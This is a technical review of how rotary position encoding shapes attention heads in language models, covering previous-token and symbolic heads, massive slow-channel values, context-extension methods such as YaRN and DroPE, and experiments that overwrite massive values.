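To make a head attend to the previous token, Barbero and colleagues give every token the same query and the same key, with a phase of −θ between them in each pair. If A is a pair's amplitude divided by √d, its contribution to the logit is

A cos(θ(Δ − 1))

In the fastest pair, the previous token gets a score of A, while the current token and the one two places back each get 0.54 A. If A is about 11, the previous token leads both by 5 and gets about 150 times the attention weight of each. In the slowest pair of Llama-2-7B, the same lead would require an A of about 750 million, so only fast pairs are practical for singling out the previous token.

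One fast pair is still not enough at realistic sizes, because its rotation nearly repeats. Seven tokens back, the fastest pair contributes 0.96 A. In a head of 128 channels, the next pair turns 0.87 radians per token and contributes only 0.47 A at that distance, so the two pairs together clearly favour the previous token. The proof needs only one pair because it lets A grow without limit. No whole number of steps adds up to an exact number of full turns, so every other distance scores at least slightly lower, and a large enough A makes any difference decisive.

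Gemma 7B follows this construction only roughly. In its previous-token head, the logits for the previous token reached 18 to 45 percent of the maximum possible given the vectors' lengths, compared with less than 9 percent for the current token. In two heads that attend to the current token, which only need queries and keys to point the same way, the logits reached about 70 to 90 percent of the maximum.

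Without position encoding, a single head can't do this. Suppose a text consists of a start marker followed by the same token twice. Both copies have the same key, so any query gives them the same logit, and neither can receive more than half of the attention. The proof applies to a head in isolation, such as one in the first layer. In later layers the two copies may have different vectors, because earlier layers can supply information about position.

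Models with position encodings other than RoPE also form previous-token heads, but in a different way. Li ranked the heads of seven models by how much their combined query and key matrix acts like a rotation. The strongest previous-token heads typically ranked at the 79th to 89th percentile in the three models with RoPE, and at the 14th to 26th percentile in the four models with learned positions or ALiBi.

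Li also removed the sine terms from individual heads, which makes a head's preference for distances symmetrical around zero. In Pythia-410m, doing this to the strongest previous-token head raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. Models continue repeated sequences using information from previous-token heads about which token came before each earlier one. But when Li trained small models from scratch with a penalty that forced the sine terms to zero, previous-token heads still formed, though they took about 1.4 times as many steps. So a trained model can depend heavily on a mechanism that training could have replaced.

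### The dispute over decay

RoPE makes scores decay with distance when queries and keys start out aligned in every pair, but not in general, as the cosine formula showed. Designers have also justified larger bases as a way to slow the decay, but Barbero and colleagues reject this argument.

Barbero and colleagues also object that the decay argument assumes constant queries and keys, which they consider uncommon in practice. This objection is weaker, because *TriAttention* and other studies found that many heads have nearly constant queries and keys before rotation. However, a constant query and a constant key need not point in the same direction. When Barbero and colleagues drew one random query and one random key and repeated them at every position, they found no clear decay. *LLM Biases* (2026) likewise concludes that RoPE can create a positional bias, but not necessarily one that favours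 recent tokens.

Trained heads can still penalise distance, as rotary offset features do. Barbero and colleagues instead explain that a larger base helps because more channel pairs rotate slowly enough to match content across a long context.

### Testing heads by shuffling tokens

In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define positional and symbolic behaviour by what happens to a head's logits when earlier tokens change places. In a positional head, the logits stay with the positions, while in a symbolic head, which this report calls a content head, they move with the tokens. Suppose three tokens have logits of 3, 1 and 0, and the first two swap places. The logits are still 3, 1 and 0 in a positional head, but become 1, 3 and 0 in a content head.

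They prove that a head can meet both conditions exactly only if all these logits are equal. If P is the average squared change in a place's logit when another token takes that place, and S is the average squared change in a token's logit when it moves, then

variance of the logits ≤ P + S

This follows from how the logits of two different tokens at different positions are related. Replacing the first token with the second, then moving the second token to its own position, turns the first logit into the second. If neither step changes the logit much, the two logits must be close.

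To test real models, Urrutia and colleagues used a prompt with 256 lines such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's colour. They swapped two lines at a time and compared the average attention weights on those two places before and after each swap. If the averages go from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the weights moved with the lines, so the symbolic score is 1 and the positional score is 0.47. In a small Gemma 2 model, heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers were mostly symbolic.

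They also scored each rotary pair as if it were a separate head. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs positionally. The fastest pairs in some heads scored high on both, which means they spread attention almost evenly. Models from the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families showed the same connection between speed and behaviour.

A slow pair with identical keys at every token would score high on both tests. The slow pairs scored high mainly on the symbolic test, so their keys must differ between lines. The fastest pairs scored high on both tests, but this doesn't show that they are useless for choosing between neighbouring tokens. Each line has about six tokens, and the fastest pair makes a full turn in just over six, so averaging over a line removes most of its effect.

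The scores also depend on the prompt. Heads looked mostly symbolic when the question was about the first line, and more positional when it was about lines closer to the end. The definition holds each token's vector fixed, but swapping lines in a real prompt changes the vectors that later layers receive, so a late head's score partly reflects what earlier layers have done.

Urrutia and colleagues found causal evidence by training small models with one head and one rotary pair, changing only the pair's rotation speed. Models with slow pairs failed to return the symbol at a given place, and models with fast pairs failed to return the number attached to a given symbol. A third task, returning the last of several occurrences of a symbol, combines the two abilities. One pair was not enough for this task, but a model with two pairs could do it if one pair didn't rotate and the other rotated slowly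 enough.

### Learning and longer inputs

In a follow-up, *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues studied when these behaviours appear and how well they carry over to longer inputs. They trained 12-layer models with one head per layer on two puzzles, each with up to four steps. One puzzle requires the model to go back the number of places given in the input, and the other requires it to find an earlier item identified by a letter.

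Accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads had become clearly positional or clearly symbolic. The number puzzle required both kinds, and the model learned to solve one-step problems first, then longer ones as more positional heads appeared. The letter puzzle required only symbolic heads, and the model learned to solve problems of all lengths at nearly the same time, when the last symbolic head it needed had formed.

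On longer inputs, the letter model stayed above 90 percent accuracy up to 850 tokens, about 53 times its training length, while the number model barely generalised. The geometry of a single pair helps explain the difference. If a head has to tell n places apart by their angles, at least two of them must lie within 2π/n of each other on the circle. With vectors of length 1, the gap between the best and second-best logits is then at most about 2π²/n², or 0.077 for 16 places and 0.002 for 100. A symbolic head only has to separate the letters, whose number doesn't grow with the input. With eight letters and a slow pair like the one in the trained model, the corresponding limit is 0.26 for 16 tokens and 0.13 for 100. A trained model can widen these gaps by using longer vectors or combining several pairs.

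Urrutia and colleagues found a similar difference in GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on one-step versions of the puzzles, without reasoning. With 100 items, all three models scored below 10 percent on numbers and above 65 percent on letters. This is weak evidence about RoPE, since the companies have not published the models' full designs and counting back through a long list may be difficult for other reasons.

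### Heads that attend at a fixed distance

In some heads, attention concentrates on tokens at a fixed distance from the current one, which appears as a diagonal line in a plot of the weights. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* calls a head slash-dominant if its average attention weight at some distance is at least 0.1. This threshold is lenient, since a head can meet it with 90 percent of its attention elsewhere. The measurements used 500 long prompts, cut to 6,000 tokens, and left out the first four positions because they attract unusually high attention. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B all had slash-dominant heads at distances from 0 to 4.

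The pattern doesn't depend on meaningful text. With prompts of 6,000 random tokens, the average weight at the preferred distance was generally as high as before or higher, and most heads kept more than half of their earlier weight. This fits the earlier finding that the queries, the keys or both lie almost entirely along one direction in these heads. Their lengths also varied by about 12 percent or less, so the coefficients a and b are nearly the same for every token, and most of the variation has to come from rotation.

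Stopping the rotation of six fast pairs weakened the pattern more than stopping six slow pairs. Stopping six medium pairs had a mild effect, between the other two.

The paper describes this as removing frequencies, but the test only stopped the six pairs from rotating, and they still contributed to the logit. A slow pair hardly rotates over four tokens, so stopping it could mainly affect how strongly distant tokens compete. The test shows that these heads work without the rotation of those slow pairs, but it doesn't show that the pairs contribute nothing. Deleting them would probably have little effect too, because nearly constant contributions cancel in the softmax.

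A head can therefore have massive values in its slow pairs while smaller, faster pairs determine where it attends. But in the Gemma 7B heads that attend to the current or previous token, the fast pairs are large, so the large pairs do produce the attention pattern.

### Reconciling the two accounts

The findings seem to conflict. If queries and keys are nearly constant in the largest pairs, those pairs can't do much to distinguish ordinary tokens, so it is unclear how they could carry content. The same pairs are also at least partly positional if they lower the scores of distant tokens.

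The answer depends partly on the head. Some heads attend to the previous token, and others search the whole context. *AdaRoPE* found in a simplified retrieval problem that the useful frequencies depend on how wide a window a head must cover. But differences between heads can't be the whole answer, because many heads do both.

*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* shows this by combining the deletion test described earlier with a second test that only stops a pair's rotation. If deletion changes the attention weights a lot and stopping the rotation changes them little, the head uses the pair mainly for content. In Qwen3-4B, heads that attend from a question to the passage that answers it used their slowest pairs this way. For a band of somewhat faster pairs, and for those faster still, stopping the rotation also changed the weights substantially, so their effect was positional.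 Many individual heads showed both patterns.

In small models trained on 2,048 tokens, this band lay at pairs that need about 2,650 to 4,080 tokens for a full turn. These pairs count as slow because they complete only half to three-quarters of a turn within the training context, yet their effect is positional. The division between position and content is therefore not simply one between fast and slow pairs.

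The large pairs of Llama 2 rotate more slowly than that, but still fast enough for position to matter. At the average band that Oka and colleagues measured, a pair rotates about 106 degrees over the 4,096-token context and less than 3 degrees over 100 tokens. Such a pair can match content among nearby tokens and still substantially change the scores of distant ones.

The content that a large pair carries may also be very coarse. Barbero and colleagues examined a Gemma 7B head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start marker. Fast pairs help the head to pick out the previous token. A large slow pair, which turns about 0.0002 radians per token, directs attention to the start marker. In this pair, all ordinary tokens had a query of about (−4.1, 11.3) and a key of about (11.2, −3.5), while the start marker's key was about (−2.5, 1.3). The dot products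 are

ordinary token: (−4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(−3.5) ≈ −85.5
start marker: (−4.1)(−2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) ≈ 24.9

The head has 256 channels, so dividing by √256 = 16 gives a gap of 6.9 between the logits. This pair alone multiplies the start marker's weight relative to an ordinary token by about 1,000. The pair treats all ordinary tokens nearly alike, so the only content it carries is whether a token is the start marker, even though Barbero and colleagues call it a semantic channel.

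The same numbers imply that the pair also reduces attention to distant ordinary tokens. Their queries and keys start 127 degrees apart, and rotation widens the angle to 180 degrees at a distance of about 4,500 tokens. The pair's contribution to the logit falls from −5.3 to −8.8, which lowers a token's attention weight relative to a nearby one by a factor of about 30. At the end of Gemma's 8,192-token context, the contribution is −6.4, still below its starting value, so the pair meets Jonasson's definition of a rotary offset feature. The start marker's contribution stays positive at every distance in the context.

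This pair is therefore nearly constant among nearby ordinary tokens, lowers the scores of distant ones, and separates the start marker from all of them. This is only one pair in one head, but Jonasson's example from Phi-1 is similar: pair 12 suppresses distant tokens and helps select attention sinks.

Small deviations from the constant vector could also carry finer content. In the Gemma pair, if the dot products of ordinary tokens varied by 5 percent either way, their logits would differ by up to 0.5, enough to change the ratio of two attention weights by a factor of about 1.7. That is small compared with the factor of 1,000 for the start marker, though a pair with a larger amplitude could have a larger effect. The symbolic scores of slow pairs suggest that at least some of them distinguish ordinary tokens. But Urrutia and colleagues grouped pairs by speed, not size, so the tokens could differ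 mainly in slow pairs without massive values.

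## What the slow channels do in longer contexts

A slow pair can match content or lower the scores of distant tokens as long as its angle stays in the range that training covered. A text longer than the training context takes it out of that range. In Llama-2-7B, pair 50 turns 176 degrees over the training context of 4,096 tokens. Over 8,192 tokens it turns 352 degrees, and training did not cover the second half of that rotation. A fast pair goes through the whole circle many times during training, so longer texts add almost no new angles.

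At the new angles, a pair's contribution can rise with distance, when in training it only fell. If pair 50 starts at its peak with amplitude A, its contribution falls to nearly −A by the end of the training context. It then climbs back to 0.99 A at 8,192 tokens, so the pair adds almost as much to the score of a token at that distance as to that of a token next to the query.

Rotary offset features can fail the same way. In the earlier example, pair 12 of Phi-1 contributed −4.0 at distance zero. Its contribution rises above that value at about 2,300 tokens, just beyond the training context, and reaches +10 at 4,300 tokens. Unless other pairs counteracted it, the pair would give a token at that distance about a million times as much weight as the nearest ones.

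Unseen angles may not fully explain failures on long texts. A smaller base makes the slow pairs cover more of the circle during training, but *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) shows that a model with an unsuitable base can keep a low perplexity on long texts while losing the ability to retrieve information from them. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* attributes the damage from the new angles to the clusters of queries and keys spreading out and overlapping, so that attention sinks absorb less attention. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2025) found that attention declines over short distances but rises again at long ones, and traced the rise to particular learned components of RoPE.

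### Why a rotating content channel eventually fails

Barbero and colleagues prove that, in a head with a single rotary pair, a content channel that rotates at all can't stay reliable in an unlimited context. If the context is long enough, at least one placement of the tokens will prevent the head from keeping nearly all of its attention on a target token.

The proof relies on the fact that a token can get more than half of the attention only if its logit is the largest. Over enough tokens, the pair also comes arbitrarily close to every angle, so moving a token far enough can make its logit positive or negative. If the target's logit is positive, moving the target can make it negative. If that logit is still the largest, all the others are negative too, and moving another token to make its logit positive puts that token ahead of the target. If the target's logit was zero or negative to begin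 with, the second move is enough.

For example, suppose a pair of channels rotates 0.001 radians per token. The target's key points the same way as the query and a distractor's key points the opposite way, both with an amplitude of 10. Near the query, they contribute 10 and −10 to their attention scores. At a distance of 2,000 tokens, they contribute −4.2 and 4.2, so the distractor scores higher. The order changes after a quarter turn, which takes 1,571 tokens. It takes about 13,600 tokens for the slowest pair in Llama-2-7B and about 640,000 for the slowest pair with Llama 3's base of 500,000.

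The theorem shows that some arrangement of tokens makes the head fail, but not how common such arrangements are. It also covers a single pair, while real heads add up many. Barbero and colleagues consider the one-pair case informative because high-norm bands often centre on a single frequency. By that reasoning, a head that relies on one massive slow pair to tell tokens apart is especially vulnerable to such arrangements, though a large norm doesn't prove that a head uses the pair this way.

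### Leaving the slowest pairs unrotated

Barbero and colleagues' remedy, p-RoPE, rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs. They included it in their comparison of Gemma 2B models trained from scratch. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers. The RoPE variants used a base of 10,000, except in the row for the larger base.

| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
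|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| RoPE, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Slowest quarter unrotated (p = 0.75) | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter removed | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters unrotated (p = 0.25) | 4.530 | 6.511 |

The version with p = 0.75 did best on both, but it beat ordinary RoPE by only 0.02 and 0.001. All models trained and ran with a context of 8,192 tokens, so the experiment shows that a model can learn equally well at that length without rotating its slowest pairs. Barbero and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether p-RoPE helps in longer contexts. The unrotated quarter starts at pair 96 of 128. In Gemma 7B the high norms begin at about pair 102, so the change probably affects the pairs where massive values would form.

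Oka and colleagues made the same change to trained models without retraining them. They stopped rotating the slowest 10, 25 or 50 percent of pairs and measured perplexity on texts of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Band index | All rotate | 10% stopped | 25% stopped | 50% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 53.5 of 64 | 2.54 | 2.58 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Llama 3 | 43.4 of 64 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.5 |
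| Qwen3 | 51.0 of 64 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 |
| Gemma | 116.7 of 128 | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.7 | over 100 |
| Phi-3 | 36.7 of 64 | 2.84 | 46.1 | 46.4 | over 100 |

The researchers conclude that pairs that rotate more slowly than the band of large pairs contribute little. Phi-3 is an exception, possibly because some of its layers attend to only part of the text. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, perplexity jumped once the researchers also stopped the rotation of pairs in the band.

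Stopping the rotation of the slowest quarter of Qwen3's pairs changed nothing, although that quarter includes the band at pair 51. Pair 51 turns only about 4 degrees over 4,096 tokens, compared with 114 degrees for pair 53 of Llama 2, so there was hardly any rotation to stop.

These results concern the large slow pairs more directly than most work on long contexts. A model trained without slow rotation does as well as one trained with it, but an already trained Llama 2 depends on the rotation of a band of slow pairs. The test stops the rotation of several pairs at once, so it doesn't measure how much of the damage comes from the largest one.

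### Slowing the rotation to fit longer texts

Developers usually extend a model's context by slowing its rotation. If s is the new context length divided by the old one, the speed of pair i changes from θ_i to γ_i θ_i. Three common methods choose γ_i as follows:

position interpolation: γ_i = 1/s
NTK-aware scaling: γ_i = (1/s)^(2i/(d−2))
YaRN: γ_i = κ_i + (1 − κ_i)/s

In YaRN, κ_i goes from 1 for fast pairs to 0 for slow ones. If s is 4, position interpolation slows even the fastest pair from 1 to 0.25 radians per token, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. NTK-aware scaling and YaRN leave the fastest pairs almost unchanged. All three methods slow the slowest pair to a quarter of its original speed.

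Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that any such method has to do this, because a pair that didn't complete a turn in training stays within the angles it covered then only if γ_i is at most 1/s.

Scaling has the drawback of changing scores at distances the model already handled. Suppose pair 53 of Llama-2-7B contributes its maximum of 10 to the score at distance zero. At 3,000 tokens, it contributes 1.1 at its original speed and 9.3 at a quarter of that speed. At 100 tokens, it contributes about 10 at either speed. Scaling therefore mainly affects long-distance attention in heads that use slow pairs.

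Gelberg and colleagues illustrate this with two heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B. When they applied YaRN with s = 2, the average attention pattern of a positional head stayed nearly the same. In a content head, attention shifted substantially among the tokens around a fact hidden in a long text. Two heads are too few to show how general this is, but tests of a whole model are consistent with it. On texts up to twice its training length, a model with YaRN kept its perplexity steady but retrieved no more than if the text had been cut to the original length.

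Those tests used no training on long texts. With such training, models can adapt to the new speeds. The large pairs stay roughly where they were, as Oka and colleagues found in Llama 3 and two other models. Llama 2's band index went from 53.5 to 51.9 after extension with YaRN, and Phi-3's went from 36.7 to 39.3 after extension with a related method, LongRoPE.

Oka and colleagues also tried setting the base equal to the training length before training their small models. This moved the band to about pair 60 of 64. It improved results on texts longer than those in training but worsened them on shorter ones. With a training length of 2,048 tokens, perplexity on 1,024-token texts was 21.5, compared with 19.7 for a base of 10,000.

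### Removing RoPE after training

Gelberg and colleagues propose training a model with RoPE and then removing it. Their method, DroPE, stops the rotation in every layer and briefly retrains the model at its original context length.

Training starts with RoPE because models learn faster with it. Without position encoding, if a text repeats one token, every key gives a query the same logit, so every head spreads its attention evenly. Changing the query or key weights has no effect on this, so their gradients are exactly zero. With RoPE, the logits vary with distance even in this text.

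Ordinary text is more varied, but at the start of training all token vectors consist of small random numbers and are therefore close together. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if these vectors differ by at most a small amount ε, then with high probability both the positional preferences in a model without positional encoding and the gradients that would strengthen them are at most a constant times ε in every layer. They also measured larger gradients towards attending to the current or previous token with RoPE than without it in every layer, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Since heads with these patterns rely mostly on fast pairs, the slow pairs probably contribute little to this advantage.

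In the first experiment, they trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens. For DroPE, they removed RoPE after 14 billion tokens and used the remaining 2 billion for retraining. The resulting model matched the perplexity of the model that kept RoPE throughout, and had lower perplexity than a model trained without any positional encoding. They then tested retrieval at twice the training length. Each test hides several labelled items in a long text, and the table shows the percentage of 500 trials that succeeded.

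| Model | Items for several labels | One item among many | All items for one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with position interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoPE with NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| No encoding from the start | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

With the same amount of training, DroPE scored highest on every test, but the model that never had a positional encoding came close on two of them. Much of the benefit at this length therefore seems to come from having no rotation, while training with RoPE first helps most when the model has to find several items.

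DroPE also works on existing models. SmolLM-360M, which has a context of 2,048 tokens, recovered more than 95 percent of its original performance after less than 5 billion tokens of retraining, under 1 percent of its original training. Longer retraining runs used 30 to 120 billion tokens. The DroPE version averaged 30.5 on four long-text tasks and a retrieval test, against 19.9 with YaRN and 3.0 for the unchanged model. Llama-2-7B averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks after 20 billion tokens of DroPE retraining, against 21.9 with NTK-aware scaling, the better of the two scaling methods tested. The DroPE models were trained on billions more tokens than the models they were compared with, which may account for some of the gain.

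If RoPE were removed, any part of a massive slow pair's contribution that all keys share would cancel in the softmax at every distance, so the pair could no longer act as a rotary offset feature. Differences between tokens would remain but would no longer change with distance. Both effects follow from the attention formula. Gelberg and colleagues tested attention and performance, but did not test whether the massive values shrink during retraining.

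### How often a token preference reverses

The theorem by Barbero and colleagues covers one pair of channels. *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026) studies the sum of many pairs. It proves that as the context grows, the probability that a much farther position outscores a nearer one approaches one half. The probability that a key outscores another at one position but loses to it at a different position also approaches one half. Increasing the base helps attention distinguish tokens but makes it worse at distinguishing positions.

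The reason is that many waves of different speeds add up to something like random noise with an average of zero. According to Wu and colleagues, this analysis assumes that no pair's amplitude dominates, and a massive slow pair can break that assumption. Their own theory lets each pair have any amplitude and defines two kinds of failure.

Semantic reversal occurs when a change in distance alone changes which of two keys has the higher logit for a query. Let D(Δ) be the first key's logit minus the second's when both are at distance Δ from the query, and let D(0) be positive. The reversal probability is the share of distances in the context at which D is negative. For the pair in the earlier example, D is negative from 1,571 tokens onwards, so the probability is 21 percent in a context of 2,000 tokens and 50 percent in one of 3,142.

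Positional insensitivity occurs when moving a key by one token changes its logit S too little. The measure is

g(Δ) = |S(Δ + 1) − S(Δ)| / √(Σ_i A_i²)

where A_i is the amplitude of pair i, including the scale factor. The head is insensitive at that distance if g falls below a chosen threshold.

Both failures depend on the high-frequency norm share, which compares the fast pairs with all pairs:

r = √(Σ_fast A_i²) / √(Σ_all A_i²)

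Whether a pair counts as fast depends on the context length. For Qwen3-8B, with the 1 percent error tolerance that Wu and colleagues use, a pair has to complete about 1,030 turns within the context to count as fast. In a context of 32,768 tokens, 8 of the 64 pairs do, and in one of 131,072 tokens, 14 do.

Fast pairs add fluctuations that can reverse a preference, while slow pairs barely change from one token to the next. A large share of fast pairs therefore risks semantic reversal, and a small share risks positional insensitivity. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a given query and two given keys, there can be a context length beyond which at least one of these failures exceeds its chosen limit, though shorter contexts aren't guaranteed to be safe. The result requires that all channels rotate, that the vectors stay the same at every length, and that the distribution of D over distances is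 approximately normal. The calculated minimum for reversals must also cross the chosen limit within the range of lengths considered.

The bound is also very loose. Suppose g has to reach 0.1 somewhere in the context. This is a modest requirement, since a head with equal amplitudes in all pairs typically has a g of about 0.15. With Qwen3-8B's rotation speeds and the same 1 percent tolerance, the formula rules out nothing until the context reaches about 5 billion tokens, when even the slowest pair counts as fast. The theorem therefore establishes a conflict in principle but can't explain why models fail at 32,000 tokens.

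### Measuring and rescaling trained heads

Wu and colleagues offer a practical tool, RoPE Profiler, which takes queries and keys saved during an ordinary test and recalculates their logits at many distances. Its Semantic Score is one minus the average reversal probability, and its Positional Score is the average of g. They ranked 49 task settings by each score for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reasoning tasks were more prone to semantic reversal than the other tasks, and retrieval tasks with several labelled items were more prone to positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.66 and differed most on tasks that require finding the element next to a given one.

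Wu and colleagues then changed the fast pairs in the 5 or 10 percent of heads most sensitive to each task. They weakened these pairs or stopped their rotation for tasks prone to reversal, and strengthened them for the other tasks. Accuracy improved in 63 percent of settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65 percent for Llama, by up to 25 points.

These figures overstate the benefit because the best of several adjustments was chosen and scored on the same questions. Llama's gain of 25 points means 3 correct answers out of 12 instead of none. Many other settings had only 25 questions, so one answer was worth 4 points. A test with 150 questions about earlier topics in a conversation is more informative. On that test, Qwen improved from 58 to 66 percent and Llama from 74 to 80 percent.

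Strengthening fast pairs can also greatly reduce accuracy. On one retrieval test, doubling them in 5 percent of heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 83 to 5 percent, while Qwen's rose from 96 to 97 percent.

### What a massive slow pair does to these measures

Wu and colleagues didn't examine massive values separately, but their definitions imply that the effect depends on whether the two keys differ in the massive pair. If they don't, the pair drops out of D and can't prevent a reversal. If they do, the pair can preserve the preference while it has barely rotated. Suppose a slow pair gives the right key a lead of 10 and the fast pairs add fluctuations with a standard deviation of 2. A reversal would then need a fluctuation of five standard deviations. Once the slow pair has rotated a quarter turn, the lead is gone, and after half a turn the wrong key leads by 10. Around that point, the head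 would score the wrong key higher almost every time, which is much worse than chance.

Unrotated pairs avoid this. As Wu and colleagues note about p-RoPE, they add a fixed amount to the lead, which can keep the right key ahead at any distance if the amount favours that key. This amount cancels when a head compares the same key at two positions, so it provides no information about position.

A massive pair can also make the Positional Score misleading. Suppose eight fast pairs each have an amplitude of 1, and moving a key by one token changes its logit by 0.5. Then g is 0.18. Adding a slow pair with an amplitude of 10 lowers g to about 0.05, but the logit still changes by almost exactly 0.5 and the ratio of the two attention weights stays almost the same. A low Positional Score in a head with massive values therefore doesn't show that the head distinguishes neighbouring tokens poorly.

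## What happens to a model when massive values are disrupted

To learn what a model needs its massive values for, Jin and colleagues overwrote them and tested which abilities suffered. They concluded that massive values matter much more for contextual knowledge (information given in the prompt) than for parametric knowledge (information stored in the weights). The damage was severe, but their tests don't show that it was specific to contextual knowledge.

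### Overwriting the largest channel

For every token and every head, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest entry of the query with the average of the whole query tensor. They treated the keys in the same way. If x(i, j, k) is the entry of token i in channel k of head j, the rule is

x(i, j, k) → mean(x), if k is the channel where x(i, j, k) is largest

and all other entries keep their values. They did this only while the model read the prompt. The queries and keys of generated tokens stayed intact because, they explain, disrupting both stages would compromise the model's basic ability to model language.

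The contextual tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), algebra problems with five answer options (AQUA-RAT), film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB), and passkey retrieval, in which the model must find a number hidden in repetitive filler text. The parametric tasks were questions with two possible answers, such as whether a named city is in a named country. The tests used 1,000 GSM8K problems, 1,000 reviews, 1,496 statements about cities and 200 questions on each of the other factual topics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after disruption.

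| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA-RAT | 63.8 → 16.5 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| Passkey, 128 tokens | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey, 256 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
| IMDB | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
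| Art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 81.0 → 72.0 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
| Celebrities | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

When Jin and colleagues disrupted non-massive values instead, no score changed by more than three points. In another test, they replaced between 1 and 20 of the smallest entries for each token, which again had little effect.

The choice of replacement value made little difference either. Llama3-8B solved 4.0 percent of the GSM8K problems when the mean replaced the largest entry, 1.6 percent with zero and 2.7 percent with the minimum. Gemma2-9B was also tested with the maximum, and it scored between 14.3 and 15.2 percent with all four replacements. Scores this low leave little room for the methods to differ, but the results make it unlikely that the damage was specific to using the mean.

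### Scores below chance

A model that guessed "positive" or "negative" for every film review would be right about half the time. Llama3-8B scored 11 percent. If half of the answers it did give were right, only about 22 percent of its outputs contained a usable answer. By the same reasoning, the share was about 13 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 4 percent for Gemma2-9B.

Accuracy fell below chance on other tasks too. On AQUA-RAT, where guessing would score 20 percent, all three models scored lower. Jin and colleagues also tested simple logic problems, such as how A compares with C if A is greater than B and B is greater than C. Guessing among the three options would score 33 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77 to 3 percent and Mistral-7B from 59 to 12 percent.

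The disrupted outputs that Jin and colleagues print for IMDB suggest that the models lost track of the task, which is different from being unable to take in the review. Gemma2-9B offered to help brainstorm a film. Llama3-8B produced text that reads like a film review, and in one case it repeated the instruction to answer "Negative" or "Positive" without giving a verdict. Qwen2.5-7B suggested continuing a story with a scene in which a woman called Lena discusses Ingmar Bergman's films. Lena and Bergman both appear in a review printed as an example of the data, so some content from the prompt evidently reached the output.

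The rise in perplexity also suggests general damage. On IMDB, it rose from 8.4 to 112.6 in Llama3-8B but only from 8.5 to 14.7 in Qwen2.5-7B, even though Qwen's accuracy fell further. Jin and colleagues report perplexity for three contextual tasks but no factual ones, so their figures can't show whether the models were less impaired on factual prompts in general.

### Differences between the two groups of tasks

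The factual scores look robust partly because guessing on a question with two possible answers gives 50 percent. Llama3-8B's score on art questions fell from 43.5 points above chance to 14, a loss of about two thirds. On Cities, its best factual task after disruption, it lost about a quarter of its above-chance score. The average loss across all three models and five topics was about 44 percent of the above-chance score, which is not minor, though it is smaller than the near-total collapse on passkeys.

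Scoring also affects the two groups of tasks differently. A factual question needs a one-word answer, while a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps, and a single mistake usually makes the answer wrong. A model that got each step right 73 percent of the time would solve only about 15 percent of six-step problems. After the disruption, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 73 percent on factual questions and 15 percent on GSM8K. This match is only suggestive, because accuracy on yes-or-no questions isn't the same as accuracy per step, but the calculation shows that equal damage to every step could produce very unequal scores.

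The tasks also don't separate cleanly into contextual and parametric. To judge whether Lodz is in the Dominican Republic, a model has to read both names in the prompt and relate them to each other. Llama3-8B still got 88 percent of such statements right, so it could evidently use short prompts. Jin and colleagues count passkey retrieval as contextual understanding, but they explain in their appendix that it only requires locating the number, without understanding the text. The GSM8K problems came from that dataset's public training set, so a model may have seen some of them and could partly rely on memory.

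Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, found a similar split when they compared language models with versions trained further to handle images. In three such pairs without QK-norm, the image-trained version scored 12 to 14 points lower on GSM8K and 8 to 10 points lower on a test of exact instruction-following. Scores on BoolQ and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by between −2.3 and +4.5 points. BoolQ tests contextual knowledge, because it asks yes-or-no questions about a passage in the prompt, yet performance on it held up as well as on MMLU. At least in these models, dependence on the prompt didn't determine which tasks suffered. Choi and colleagues attribute the losses to weaker attention sinks.

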